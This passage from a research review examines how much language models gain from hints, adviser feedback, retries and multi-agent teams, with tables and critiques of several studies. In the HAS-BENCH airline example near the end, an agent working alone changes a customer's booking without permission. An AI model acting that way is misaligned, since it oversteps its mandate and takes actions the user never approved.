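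Judge bias can explain much of the earlier result, but probably not all of it. The win rates in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* rose by 29 and 35 points when the reward model's input included the user's complaint, which removed most of the apparent harm. That still left roughly a tie, which can't be explained by the complaint being missing from the input.

The newer study's figures suggest something similar. On real complaints, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback in 55.4% of pairs and the one with feedback in 32.5%. Since feedback raised the repair rate by 19 points, only the revision with feedback must have resolved the complaint in at least 19% of pairs. If the judge had chosen correctly in all of those, the totals would have been about 43% without feedback and 45% with it. The two revisions would then be nearly tied, or the one with feedback would have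 a modest lead if such pairs made up more than 19% of the total.

The rest of the judge's preference may be partly justified. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that when both revisions fix the fault, the one made without feedback can still be better written. The two studies also measure different things. A revision can do exactly what the user asked and still be the worse answer overall, so a high repair rate is compatible with a win rate near 50%.

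Their baselines differ too. GPT-4o-mini wrote its fresh answer without seeing the weak chatbot's faulty one, but it did see the faulty answer when it wrote the feedback-based one, and may have kept some of its flaws. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the model the faulty answer in both conditions, so this disadvantage cancels out. A stronger model that starts again may also avoid the original fault without being told about it, so feedback has less to add. The earlier study scored answers with a reward model that graded each one separately. That reward model may well favor polished answers too, but the newer study didn't test it.

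Training experiments give some indirect evidence that real complaints contain useful information. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an 8-billion-weight model on rewritten WildChat answers. The copy trained on rewrites guided by users' complaints beat the original ChatGPT answers in 52.0% of comparisons, against 46.3% for a copy trained on answers rewritten from scratch. The AI judge here had read the user's earlier conversations, so it knew more about what the person wanted. The guided rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) later trained four small models on users' real follow-up messages and improved most of their benchmark scores.

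In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by contrast, training on feedback-based answers worked better than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions, but worse in all four on longer, harder ones. All these results come from changing a model's weights, so they show that complaints contain useful information, but not how much a given model gains from one during a conversation.

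Real users also leave much of their dissatisfaction unsaid. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models while privately noting their reactions. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but only 450 were evident in the messages to the model. In the other 550, even a model that used feedback perfectly would have had no complaint to act on.

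To test the disagreement directly, researchers could have the same models produce three answers: one written from scratch, one revised without feedback and one revised with it. The people who complained would then say which they preferred. Outside readers would be a poor substitute, since even the expert annotators used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues struggled to compare whole answers, which were long and covered many specialist subjects.

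## Giving models of different sizes the same graded hints

Comparing two models can show which one gains more from feedback, but not how the gain changes with model strength. To measure that, researchers prepare a hint for each task, cut it to several sizes, give each size to several models and record how often each model succeeds. Since every model gets the same help, differences in gain must come from the models. Models usually get the hint before their first attempt, so it doesn't give them extra tries.

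The hints in these experiments come from other models or from answer keys, so the results show how much a given amount of information helps a model, but not how much information people typically supply.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that supplies the correct answer on a random share *H* of tasks and gives no help on the rest. Because the model doesn't have to work anything out from the help, the recovery rate is *H* for every model, as in the earlier case where the gain falls in a straight line as the baseline rises. A real hint leaves the model some work to do, so the recovery rate can vary with the model's strength.

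### The opening of a correct solution

Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, used 776 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B, which solves 98.0% of them, wrote the solutions. Three smaller Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, then received part of each solution as a hint, ranging from the first 10% to the first 90%.

| Share of the solution shown | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
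|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| Gain from none to 90% | 33.2 points | 16.6 points | 10.4 points |
| Share of the gap to the 70B model closed | 60% | 81% | 79% |

The 1B model, the weakest, gained twice as many points as the 3B model and three times as many as the 8B model, but it closed the smallest share of its gap. With shorter hints, that share rose steadily with model size. A hint containing half the solution closed 27% of the gap for the 1B model, 39% for the 3B model and 48% for the 8B model. Small differences in the table may be noise, since the paper elsewhere gives a different score, 73.0%, for the unaided 3B model on the same problems.

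The largest hints also leave the model very little to do. Dong and colleagues cut the solutions by length, so a 90% hint can include the final number, which the model only has to copy. Even so, the 1B model failed on 24% of problems with a 90% hint, and did slightly worse than the 3B model did with no hint.

The same hint helped all three models by roughly the same amount when measured by the odds of success, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Half a solution multiplied the odds by 1.8 for the 1B model, 1.7 for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 8B model. A 90% hint multiplied them by 4.2, 4.6 and 3.6, respectively. The models' gains in percentage points differ mainly because they started from different success rates.

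How much a hint helps also depends on where in the solution the useful information is. On programming problems, showing the 3B model less than about 40% of the solution gave no reliable gain, but showing it 90% raised its success on one benchmark from 45.7% to 75.6%. The opening of a program probably reveals little about how to solve the problem. On a large set of Chinese school mathematics problems, the 3B model solved 46.7% without hints and another 13.6% after seeing the first tenth of a solution. It still failed on 8.7% after seeing nine-tenths. The model also got another attempt with each larger hint, so it probably solved some of the 13.6% by luck.

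### An S-shaped curve for hints and model size

Van Adrichem and colleagues instead used hints to predict how well a large model would do before anyone trained it. Small models score near zero on hard benchmarks, so their scores give no trend to extrapolate. Hints raise those scores enough to measure. The main test used Delphi, a series of models built to the same recipe at twelve levels of training computation, with 447 million to 25 billion weights. Another 22 models came from the Qwen and Gemma families.

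For GSM8K, the hints came from the benchmark's own worked solutions with the answers removed. For competition mathematics and a set of expert-level questions, a leading model wrote correct solutions, and a second model rewrote them to stop just before the answer. Of 2,360 rewritten solutions, only six still stated it. The researchers then controlled the amount of help in three ways:

- Truncation shows the first part of the solution, as in the Llama experiment.
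- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing adds a stronger model's scores for each possible next word to those of the model under test.

With truncation, success barely rose until most of the solution was visible, but with masking it rose steadily, probably because masking reveals some words from the final steps even when little of the solution is visible. Logit mixing is less useful for measuring how well models use hints, because every model's success rate approaches the stronger model's as the stronger model's scores receive more weight. Similarly, when a person edits an answer directly, the result depends on the editor.

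One formula fits all the models in a family at every hint level:

success rate = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*)·σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

*C* is the model's scale, measured as the logarithm of its training computation or number of weights, and *H* is the hint level. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *A* sets the ceiling, while *F* and *L* allow for a floor where weak models stay until scale or hints raise their success rates. The formula differed from the measured success rates by about three percentage points on average for truncation and masking. When fitted to a family's smaller models, it forecast the largest model's unaided score better than the standard method in 17 of 19 tests.

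The formula adds the effects of scale and hints, so raising *H* by one unit has the same effect as raising *C* by β₂/β₁ units. This ratio is the "exchange rate" between hints and scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues show it as contour maps, on which each line joins combinations of scale and hint level with the same success rate. The lines are roughly parallel, but their slope depends on the model family, the benchmark and the type of hint, so no single exchange rate applies to all cases. Among the Llama models, showing the 3B model 40% of a solution raised its success rate to 84.8%, the same as the unaided 8B model's, but even a 90% hint left the 1B model slightly below the unaided 3B model.

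### What the curve implies at each end

If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, the formula implies that a given hint multiplies every model's odds of success by the same number, *k*. The three Llama models came close to this pattern. The next table shows the gains from a hypothetical hint with *k* = 4, which is roughly the effect the 90% hint had on those models.

| Success without the hint | Success with the hint | Absolute gain | Normalised gain |
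|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 3% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 points | 23% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 points | 50% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 30.0 points | 60% |
| 75% | 92.3% | 17.3 points | 69% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 points | 73% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 75% |

The absolute gain is small when the baseline is very low or very high, and largest when it is 1/(1 + √*k*). That is one third for *k* = 4 and 9% for a much more informative hint with *k* = 100. The more informative the hint, the weaker the model that gains most from it. This helps explain why experiments with similar models can differ on which models benefit most.

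Normalised gain, by contrast, rises quickly among weak models and then levels off near 1 − 1/*k*. A study of weak models should therefore find that the stronger ones among them use hints better, while a study of models that already succeed most of the time should find little difference.

The measurements support the curve for weak models. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² arithmetic operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems without hints. When given truncated solutions, they solved at most 12%, even when only the final answer was missing. They had almost 100 percentage points of room to improve, but could make little use of the information.

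Giving the same hints to seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of competition problems without help also widened the gaps between their scores. The models mostly kept their order, so the slightly better ones tended to gain more. The hints separated the models well enough that one hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five unaided attempts.

### Hints for models that already do well

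The image-question study by Hou and colleagues tested strong models, which had success rates of 62% to 92% without hints. A model with 4 billion weights wrote the hints, after training on hints that had corrected real mistakes. For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku chose "firefighters" for a photograph of three people in a fire department vehicle, but correctly chose "visitors" when a hint told it to check for uniforms or casual clothes. Hints written for a different image produced no gain, so the benefit came from information specific to the image.

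Across the study's 17 model-benchmark pairs, absolute gain fell as baselines rose. The four pairs with baselines of at least 85% gained 1.0 point on average, compared with 6.2 points for the other 13, which is roughly what the S-shaped curve predicts for models that already succeed on most tasks. Normalised gain showed no significant trend (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.46), but 17 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate one.

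The researchers gave a larger model the hints written for a small model from the same company, which allows a closer comparison. The next table gives the results on the benchmarks A-OKVQA and RealWorldQA. The hint writer was trained on A-OKVQA but not on RealWorldQA, which is harder.

| Smaller and larger model | Baselines | Absolute gains | Recovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A-OKVQA** | | | |
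| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Opus | 78.3%, 91.0% | 6.0, 0.6 | 49%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Flash | 82.9%, 91.9% | 7.7, 0.2 | 62%, 28% |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 | 84.4%, 90.2% | 3.8, 0.9 | 46%, 30% |
| **RealWorldQA** | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Opus | 62.7%, 76.9% | 6.4, 1.1 | 31%, 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Flash | 65.1%, 76.8% | 11.5, 5.1 | 35%, 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 | 70.1%, 77.2% | 5.6, 6.2 | 27%, 50% |

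The smaller model gained more points in five of the six comparisons, which supports the hypothesis. It also had the higher normalised gain in those five, so headroom alone can't explain the difference. On A-OKVQA, the larger models' remaining failures were harder to repair with these hints, possibly because those questions were harder or because the hint writer had learned from the smaller models' mistakes.

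On RealWorldQA, the larger and smaller models had similar recovery rates in two of the pairs, while GPT-5.2 had a much higher rate than GPT-5 Nano. But all three larger models changed a larger share of their right answers to wrong ones than the smaller models did. Claude 4.5 Opus corrected 34% of its wrong answers but changed 8.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of only 1.1 points. The 17-pair analysis did not include the larger models' results on RealWorldQA, so its weak overall trend doesn't settle whether stronger models use hints equally well.

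Hou and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one after receiving a hint. Most often, the hint had directed attention to a prominent but irrelevant object. In other cases, the hint was useful but the model still changed to a wrong answer. Only six hints contained invented details, so even an accurate hint can do harm.

The hint writer was also less accurate than the models it helped. It answered 77.6% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly by itself, but its hints raised the accuracy of the three models it had trained with to between 84% and 91%. Strong models can thus gain from a weaker adviser that has learned where they tend to go wrong. The hint writer learned this from thousands of corrected mistakes, and few human advisers could learn from that many.

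### A puzzle on which the strongest model gained most

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) looks like a counterexample to the idea that weak models gain most. Four models had to put eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three board by sliding them into the empty space, without running code. Each model tried the same 50 puzzles, then got up to three more attempts at those it had failed. Each new attempt started from the last legal position the model had reached.

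The extra attempts came in three versions. In the retry baseline, the model received the new position as a fresh puzzle. In the second version, it also received an explanation of what had gone wrong, such as which tile it had tried to move illegally. The third version also gave the minimum number of moves needed to solve the puzzle. The study repeated all this with three sets of instructions: the bare rules, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and worked examples of a search method.

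GPT-5-Thinking rose from 30% to 68% with the search examples and the most informative feedback, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at zero. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 8% or less and reached at most 18%, which plain retries were enough to achieve.

This result contradicts a simple headroom account, but it fits the S-shaped curve. Even the strongest model failed on most puzzles at first, so all four were on the part of the curve where stronger models can gain more.

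Part of the 38-point gain came from extra attempts and saved progress rather than feedback. Under two of the three sets of instructions, GPT-5-Thinking improved as feedback became more informative, so the content of the feedback probably helped too. But with the step-by-step examples, both its success rate and GPT-5-mini's fell at each higher level of feedback. Some of this decline could be chance, because there were only 50 puzzles and each one changes the score by two percentage points.

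The gains disappeared when the researchers tried another form of help, giving the models a list of legal moves at every turn and asking them to pick one. None of the four models solved any puzzles. Every attempt by GPT-5-Thinking ended because it returned to an earlier position. The models had to reply with only a number and were shown only the previous move, so this format may have made planning harder, even if it made each move easier.

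## Pairing many models with many advisers

Unlike a prepared hint, a human adviser's comment usually responds to the mistake in the model's attempt, so the result depends on both the quality of the comment and how well the model uses it. To separate these effects, Cupiał and colleagues paired thirteen open models, with 1 to 120 billion weights, in every combination of student and adviser. The student attempts a problem, the adviser comments if the answer is wrong, and the student tries again, for up to ten attempts. They tested all 169 pairs on four task sets: Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (language puzzles) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual grid puzzles).

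In the main runs, the adviser has no answer key. It is told to identify the most important mistake without giving the final answer. On Codeforces it also receives a list of the tests the program failed, and on ARC-AGI-1 it receives a report of what was wrong with the submitted grid.

### How much of the gain comes from trying again

The table shows the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points.

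| Task set | Retries without feedback | Student's own feedback | Average adviser | Best adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produce two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain students make with an average adviser. Without a retry baseline, the whole gain would appear to come from feedback.

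The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because they use whichever adviser turned out to give each student the highest final score, which is partly luck. Someone who had to choose an adviser in advance would probably get a result between the last two columns. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, part of the advantage over retries comes from the test results and grid reports, which the adviser can pass on but a student retrying alone never sees.

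Most of the improvement comes early. The second attempt accounts for 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain, depending on the task set, and the first five attempts for 70.8% to 86.8%. If feedback repaired the same share of the remaining failures in every round, the second attempt would account for only about 12% to 14%. That share must therefore fall quickly, as it would if the first comment fixes the easy mistakes. A person with limited time would do better to correct many answers once or twice than a few answers ten times.

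### Which students gain most

The next table groups the students by their accuracy on the first attempt, and shows what they gained with their best adviser.

| First-attempt accuracy | Students | Mean gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, 4% to 14% | 7 | 43.8 | 49% |
| Omni-MATH, 24% to 29% | 2 | 40.6 | 55% |
| Omni-MATH, 42% to 55% | 4 | 22.9 | 43% |
| Codeforces, 1% to 8% | 4 | 31.9 | 33% |
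| Codeforces, 26% to 36% | 4 | 49.3 | 73% |
| Codeforces, 50% to 69% | 5 | 26.4 | 63% |

On Omni-MATH, the raw gain falls as first-attempt accuracy rises, while the normalised gain shows little trend. On Codeforces, the middle group gains the most on both measures. Linguini and ARC-AGI-1 are so hard that most students score below 17% on their first attempt, and the weakest students gain the least on these benchmarks. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, gained 1.7 points on one and 0.8 on the other.

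But first-attempt accuracy is a poor measure of strength in this experiment. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 13.5% of the Omni-MATH problems at the first attempt, compared with 44.3% for the much smaller Gemma4-E4B, yet retries without any feedback raised its score to 61.7%. Many of its first attempts probably failed for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability, such as an answer in the wrong format or a solution that ran past the length limit. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump on the second attempt can be an artefact of this kind.

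A student's score after ten attempts without feedback is a fairer baseline, because it includes what the student can do by retrying. The next table uses this baseline to group 50 combinations of student and task set. It leaves out two ARC-AGI-1 combinations, one of which started at 10.5% in one condition and about 53% in the others.

| Score after ten attempts without feedback | Combinations | Points added by the best adviser | Share of remaining failures fixed |
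|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 13 | 8.3 | 9% |
| 10% to 30% | 15 | 17.0 | 21% |
| 30% to 50% | 8 | 21.4 | 35% |
| 50% to 70% | 9 | 9.9 | 27% |
| Over 70% | 5 | 11.1 | 47% |

This roughly matches the S-shaped curve for prepared hints, which implies that gains rise and then fall as students get stronger. The weakest students have the most room to improve but can use little of it. Students in the middle gain the most points. Above 50%, the gain falls by about half, even though strong students tend to fix a larger share of their remaining errors.

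The groups mix different tasks, which could distort the pattern, but on Omni-MATH alone, gains also rise and then fall as models get stronger. The best adviser added 17 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B, and 2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. After unguided retries, these models scored 11%, 34%, and 68%, respectively.

### Solving a problem and using feedback are separate abilities

Cupiał and colleagues found that the student's identity explains 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gain between pairs, depending on the task set, and the adviser's identity explains 1.3% to 12.4%. They conclude that the ability to act on feedback is the main bottleneck.

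The conclusion is plausible, but these percentages overstate the evidence for it. Gain is measured from the first attempt, so it includes whatever the student would have gained by retrying without advice. On Omni-MATH, retries alone added 49.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 7.4 for Llama-3.2-1B. That difference counts as variation between students, even though advice didn't cause it.

The same problem affects the paper's main example, in which GPT-OSS-120B starts ahead of Gemma4-31B on Codeforces and Linguini but finishes behind it.

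| | First attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback | Ten attempts, average adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Codeforces | 68.3% | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, Codeforces | 57.5% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Linguini | 13.7% | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| Gemma4-31B, Linguini | 9.5% | 32.1% | 36.8% |

With feedback, Gemma4-31B gained 20.7 points more than GPT-OSS-120B on Codeforces. But it also gained 17.7 points more from retries alone, so most of the difference is not due to feedback.

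Gemma4-31B still gains more from advice after accounting for retries. On Codeforces, an average adviser fixed 44% of the failures that remained after Gemma4-31B's retries, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. On Linguini, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with an average adviser than without one, while Gemma4-31B did better. So uptake seems to be a separate ability from solving problems at the first attempt, though the raw gains greatly exaggerate the difference between these two models.

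### What the adviser contributes

A small share of the overall variation can still matter a lot to a particular student. The average gap between a student's final scores with its best and worst advisers ranged from 9.0 points on ARC-AGI-1 to 16.3 points on Codeforces.

In 29% to 41% of comparisons, the adviser that solved fewer problems at the first attempt produced the better result. Some of these cases must be due to the unreliable first-attempt scores, but advising probably also takes skills beyond solving, since an adviser has to find the student's particular mistake and explain it in a way the student can use.

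Strong students had less to gain from another model's feedback, because their own was nearly as good. On Omni-MATH, Gemma4-31B reached 71.5% with its own feedback and 72.9% with its best adviser's. Qwen3.5-27B did best with its own feedback. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 20.7% with its own feedback, but 51.8% with its best adviser's. GPT-OSS-120B was an exception, because it did worse with its own feedback than with plain retries.

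This suggests that strong students gained little partly because no adviser in the pool had much information that they lacked. Cupiał and colleagues tested this in a further experiment, with four Gemma models as both students and advisers, by comparing advisers that had the correct answer with advisers that didn't. On Linguini, giving advisers the answer raised the students' average final score from 19.5% to 46.3%. The gains were small on ARC-AGI-1 (from 36.2% to 40.8%), Omni-MATH and Codeforces.

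The students were the same in both conditions, so the 27 extra points on Linguini came from the adviser's knowledge. The results probably differ between task sets because a Gemma adviser can often find an error in a proof or a program by reading it, but is no better than the student at solving a language puzzle. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because an audit with one of the Gemma models as the student found them in no more than 5% of advisers' messages.

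A human adviser who doesn't know the answer either may have little to offer a strong model.

### Stopping short despite near-perfect feedback

When an adviser doesn't have the answer, a student may fail to improve because the advice was wrong. *Feedback Friction* reduces that problem by giving the adviser, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and a worked solution where one exists. A filter masks the final answer if the adviser writes it out. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had up to ten rounds to correct their answers on nine task sets.

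All of the models levelled off below their target accuracy, the score a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, which tests competition mathematics, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to eight problems.

Another model, o4-mini, then labeled why two versions of Claude 3.7 had still not solved the remaining problems in four of the task sets. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

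The paper calls these failures "feedback resistance", a label that covers at least two different problems. One is that models repeat themselves. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by the fourth attempt at the latest. The researchers tried to prevent repetition by sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any the model had already given. Scores rose but still did not reach the target.

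The other is that a model may be unable to carry out a correction even when the comment is clear. No model got above 20% on multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, an unfamiliar procedure with many steps. (GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was also imperfect there, which lowers the target but doesn't close the gap.)

The researchers looked for simpler explanations and found none. A model's confidence in its first answer didn't predict whether it would improve, and neither did the number of reasoning steps or how well known the subject was. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions can't be the cause.

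Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking also levelled off well below its target on AIME, even though it started at about 50%, compared with 20% to 35% for the other models. Stronger models did not clearly benefit more from detailed comments either. Compared with only being told that the answer was wrong, receiving GPT-4.1 mini's comments added 26.7 points on AIME for Llama 3.3, 33.3 for Llama 4 Scout and 26.7 for Llama 4 Maverick, the strongest of the three. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the shortfall may be quite different today.

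### Where the advantage of feedback narrows

In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues (2025) also mixed strong and weak models, choosing separately which model wrote a program, which commented on it and which revised it. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, feedback mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program. On APPS and DS-1000, which contain harder problems, feedback helped consistently. The obvious explanation is that strong models get few basic exercises wrong, so feedback has little to fix. Weaker models' comments were sometimes as effective as stronger models', as Cupiał and colleagues also found.

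Headroom can't fully explain the results in *Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, Iterative Agent Decoding, shows the model its best and worst attempts so far and asks it to improve on the best. The paper compares this with best-of-N, in which the model makes N independent attempts and a checker or a vote picks one. Best-of-N is a demanding baseline because it benefits from selection as well as extra attempts.

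On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they tested two models.

| | One attempt | Best-of-N | With feedback | Advantage of feedback over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.3% | 30.3% | 38.3% | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 3.6 points |

The stronger model gained less than half as many points from feedback. It also fixed a smaller share of the failures that best-of-N had left, about 6% compared with 11%. Two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, but feedback's advantage also narrowed when the researchers moved from Gemini 1.5 to the more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash on other tasks. They attribute this to the stronger model's better independent attempts, which leave less for feedback to add.

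Feedback's advantage also shrinks with more attempts. When Gemini 1.5 Flash turned rough sketches into web pages, feedback led best-of-N by 3.3 points on a measure of layout with two attempts, but by 1.0 point with six. However, feedback did more than add variety. When the researchers removed almost all the randomness from the model's output, best-of-N stalled at a score of about 22, while the version with feedback rose to about 26.

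On MINT, an older benchmark, the benefit of feedback varied widely among weak models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on reasoning, coding and household tasks, with GPT-4 playing a helpful user. In the comparison run, a "lazy" user could only say that an answer was wrong. GPT-4's feedback improved the scores of all 20 models by between 1.7 and 17.2 points, and the smallest and largest gains both went to models that had solved less than 10% of the tasks without it. The researchers also tested GPT-4, which solved more tasks without feedback than any of the 20 but lost 0.7 points when another copy of GPT-4 advised it.

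MINT also includes one of the few direct comparisons of simulated and human feedback. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of tasks after a turn of human feedback and 33.6% after a turn of feedback from GPT-4. This supports using models in place of human advisers, but only for weak students. A person might help a student as strong as GPT-4 in ways that a second copy of GPT-4 can't.

### The 45% threshold for AI collaborators

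Researchers have also studied when an AI agent benefits from working with other AI agents, which resemble advisers because they plan, check and comment on each other's work. The best-known result comes from *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Across 260 configurations on six benchmarks, the single agent's success rate was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. Teams tended to help when that rate was below about 45% and to hurt performance when it was above.

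The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of extra agents depends on the single agent's success rate. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) report that the effect is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's success rate exceeds the sample average. The effect reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is therefore just above the average for the benchmarks in the sample, and harder or easier benchmarks could have moved it.

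The key interaction term (0.236) is also not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlated results among related configurations. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. In their own validation, it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 new cases, but each case had only 20 tasks, and the team's score was the highest among four designs.

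The formula for repaired and spoiled answers gives another reason to doubt that 45% is special. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives the same break-even point for a round of discussion between agents, a success rate of r/(r + d). If the threshold is 45%, r/d is 0.82, so discussion spoils a slightly larger share of right answers than it repairs of wrong ones. Good human feedback should have a much higher r/d, and would then break even at a much higher success rate.

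#### Scales, tasks and compute

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and conclusions can depend on how an analysis treats those limits. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses Kim and colleagues' data on nine models to compare single agents with one type of team on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The teams did 1.7 percentage points worse on average, but slightly better when measured in log odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%. The reversal is due to GPT-5 nano, which rose from 5% to 35% with a team. That gain counts for far more in log odds than small losses by stronger models.

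Mixing tasks creates a different problem, because a low success rate can mean a weak model or a hard task. Yang and Shi tested the threshold on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Only two combinations of model and company were clearly below 45%, both in telecoms. The model in one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 34% of the telecoms tasks but 78% of the others, so it was not a weak model in general.

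Teams also tend to use more computation than the single agent they are compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, which included 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt by one agent and a fairer baseline was also available, such as a vote over several independent attempts. In 53 of the 123, the team did not beat the fairer baseline. Kim and colleagues held compute budgets constant, but only loosely. Yang and Shi point out that the single agents in that study took 7.2 turns on average, while the centrally managed teams took 27.7.

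Chance alone also makes gains appear to shrink as baselines rise. If a single agent is unlucky, its measured baseline is too low and the team's gain over it is too high. With 20 tasks, a success rate near 45% has a standard error of 11 points. If agents' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points and teams added the same amount at every level, the measured gain would still fall by about 2.4 points for every 10-point rise in the measured baseline.

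The same problem arises in any study of whether feedback helps weaker models more. It barely affects the hump among Cupiał and colleagues' students, because each task set has at least 300 problems. That keeps the errors to about two points, and the students' scores vary by far more.

#### The October 2026 test

Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's strength on the two companies other than the one where they measured the gain. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, comparing a single agent with a team of three built from the same model. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two combinations below 45%, where the rule predicts a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

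The test isn't entirely fair to teams. The planning agent never saw the definitions of the tools it gave orders about, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. Teams could also produce only a limited amount of text. Without the limit, one of the two losing teams matched the single agent, but it wrote 5.5 times as much.

The result was inconclusive on whether gains shrink as models get stronger. The estimated gain fell by 4.1 points for every ten points of model strength, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.1 to a rise of 6.8. The pairing of model and company mattered much more than the model's general strength.

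Even if there were a firm threshold for teams, we could infer little from it about human feedback. Copies of one model that all read the same material have no private information to share, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion among agents without private information cannot add any information. People often do have private information, though it helps only if they share it and the model uses it. When he split the evidence for each question among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, they answered 18.2% correctly after discussion, while a single copy with all the evidence answered 92.5% correctly. All five copies mentioned all of their unique evidence in only 6% of cases.

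## Long tasks with a human partner

In most of the experiments so far, a model gives an answer and an adviser comments on it. During longer work, such as changing a flight booking or writing a research proposal, a person can also answer questions, correct a plan or refuse permission for an action. The model usually works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a booking system or a code editor. It often has to choose when to consult the person, so it can miss out on help by not asking.

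### Working alone and working with a partner

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with agents working alongside a simulated user. Its 397 tasks covered coding (115), telecoms support (100), retail (94), airline service (31), research planning (30) and bargaining (27). GPT-4.1 played the user, who could supply missing facts (clarification), correct a plan or draft (feedback), or approve or block an action (control).

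Each agent attempted every task under two arrangements. It had no contact with the user under full automation, while equal partnership let it ask for all three kinds of help from a user who spoke mainly when asked. In one airline task, a customer wanted to change a booking to the cheapest flights a day later. An agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin and made the change without permission. In partnership, the agent learned that the customer wanted economy and got approval before changing the booking.

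Averaged over the six fields, working with a partner raised the success rate by 16.9 points for GPT-4.1, 13.7 for GPT-4.1-mini, 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3. The rate fell by 0.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so none is close to the best agents of late 2026.

These averages give the 30 research tasks as much weight as the 115 coding tasks. The next table weights every task equally, using counts calculated from the paper's success and recovery rates.

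| Model | Solved alone | Repaired with partner | Spoiled with partner | Solved with partner | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 | 12.8 points |
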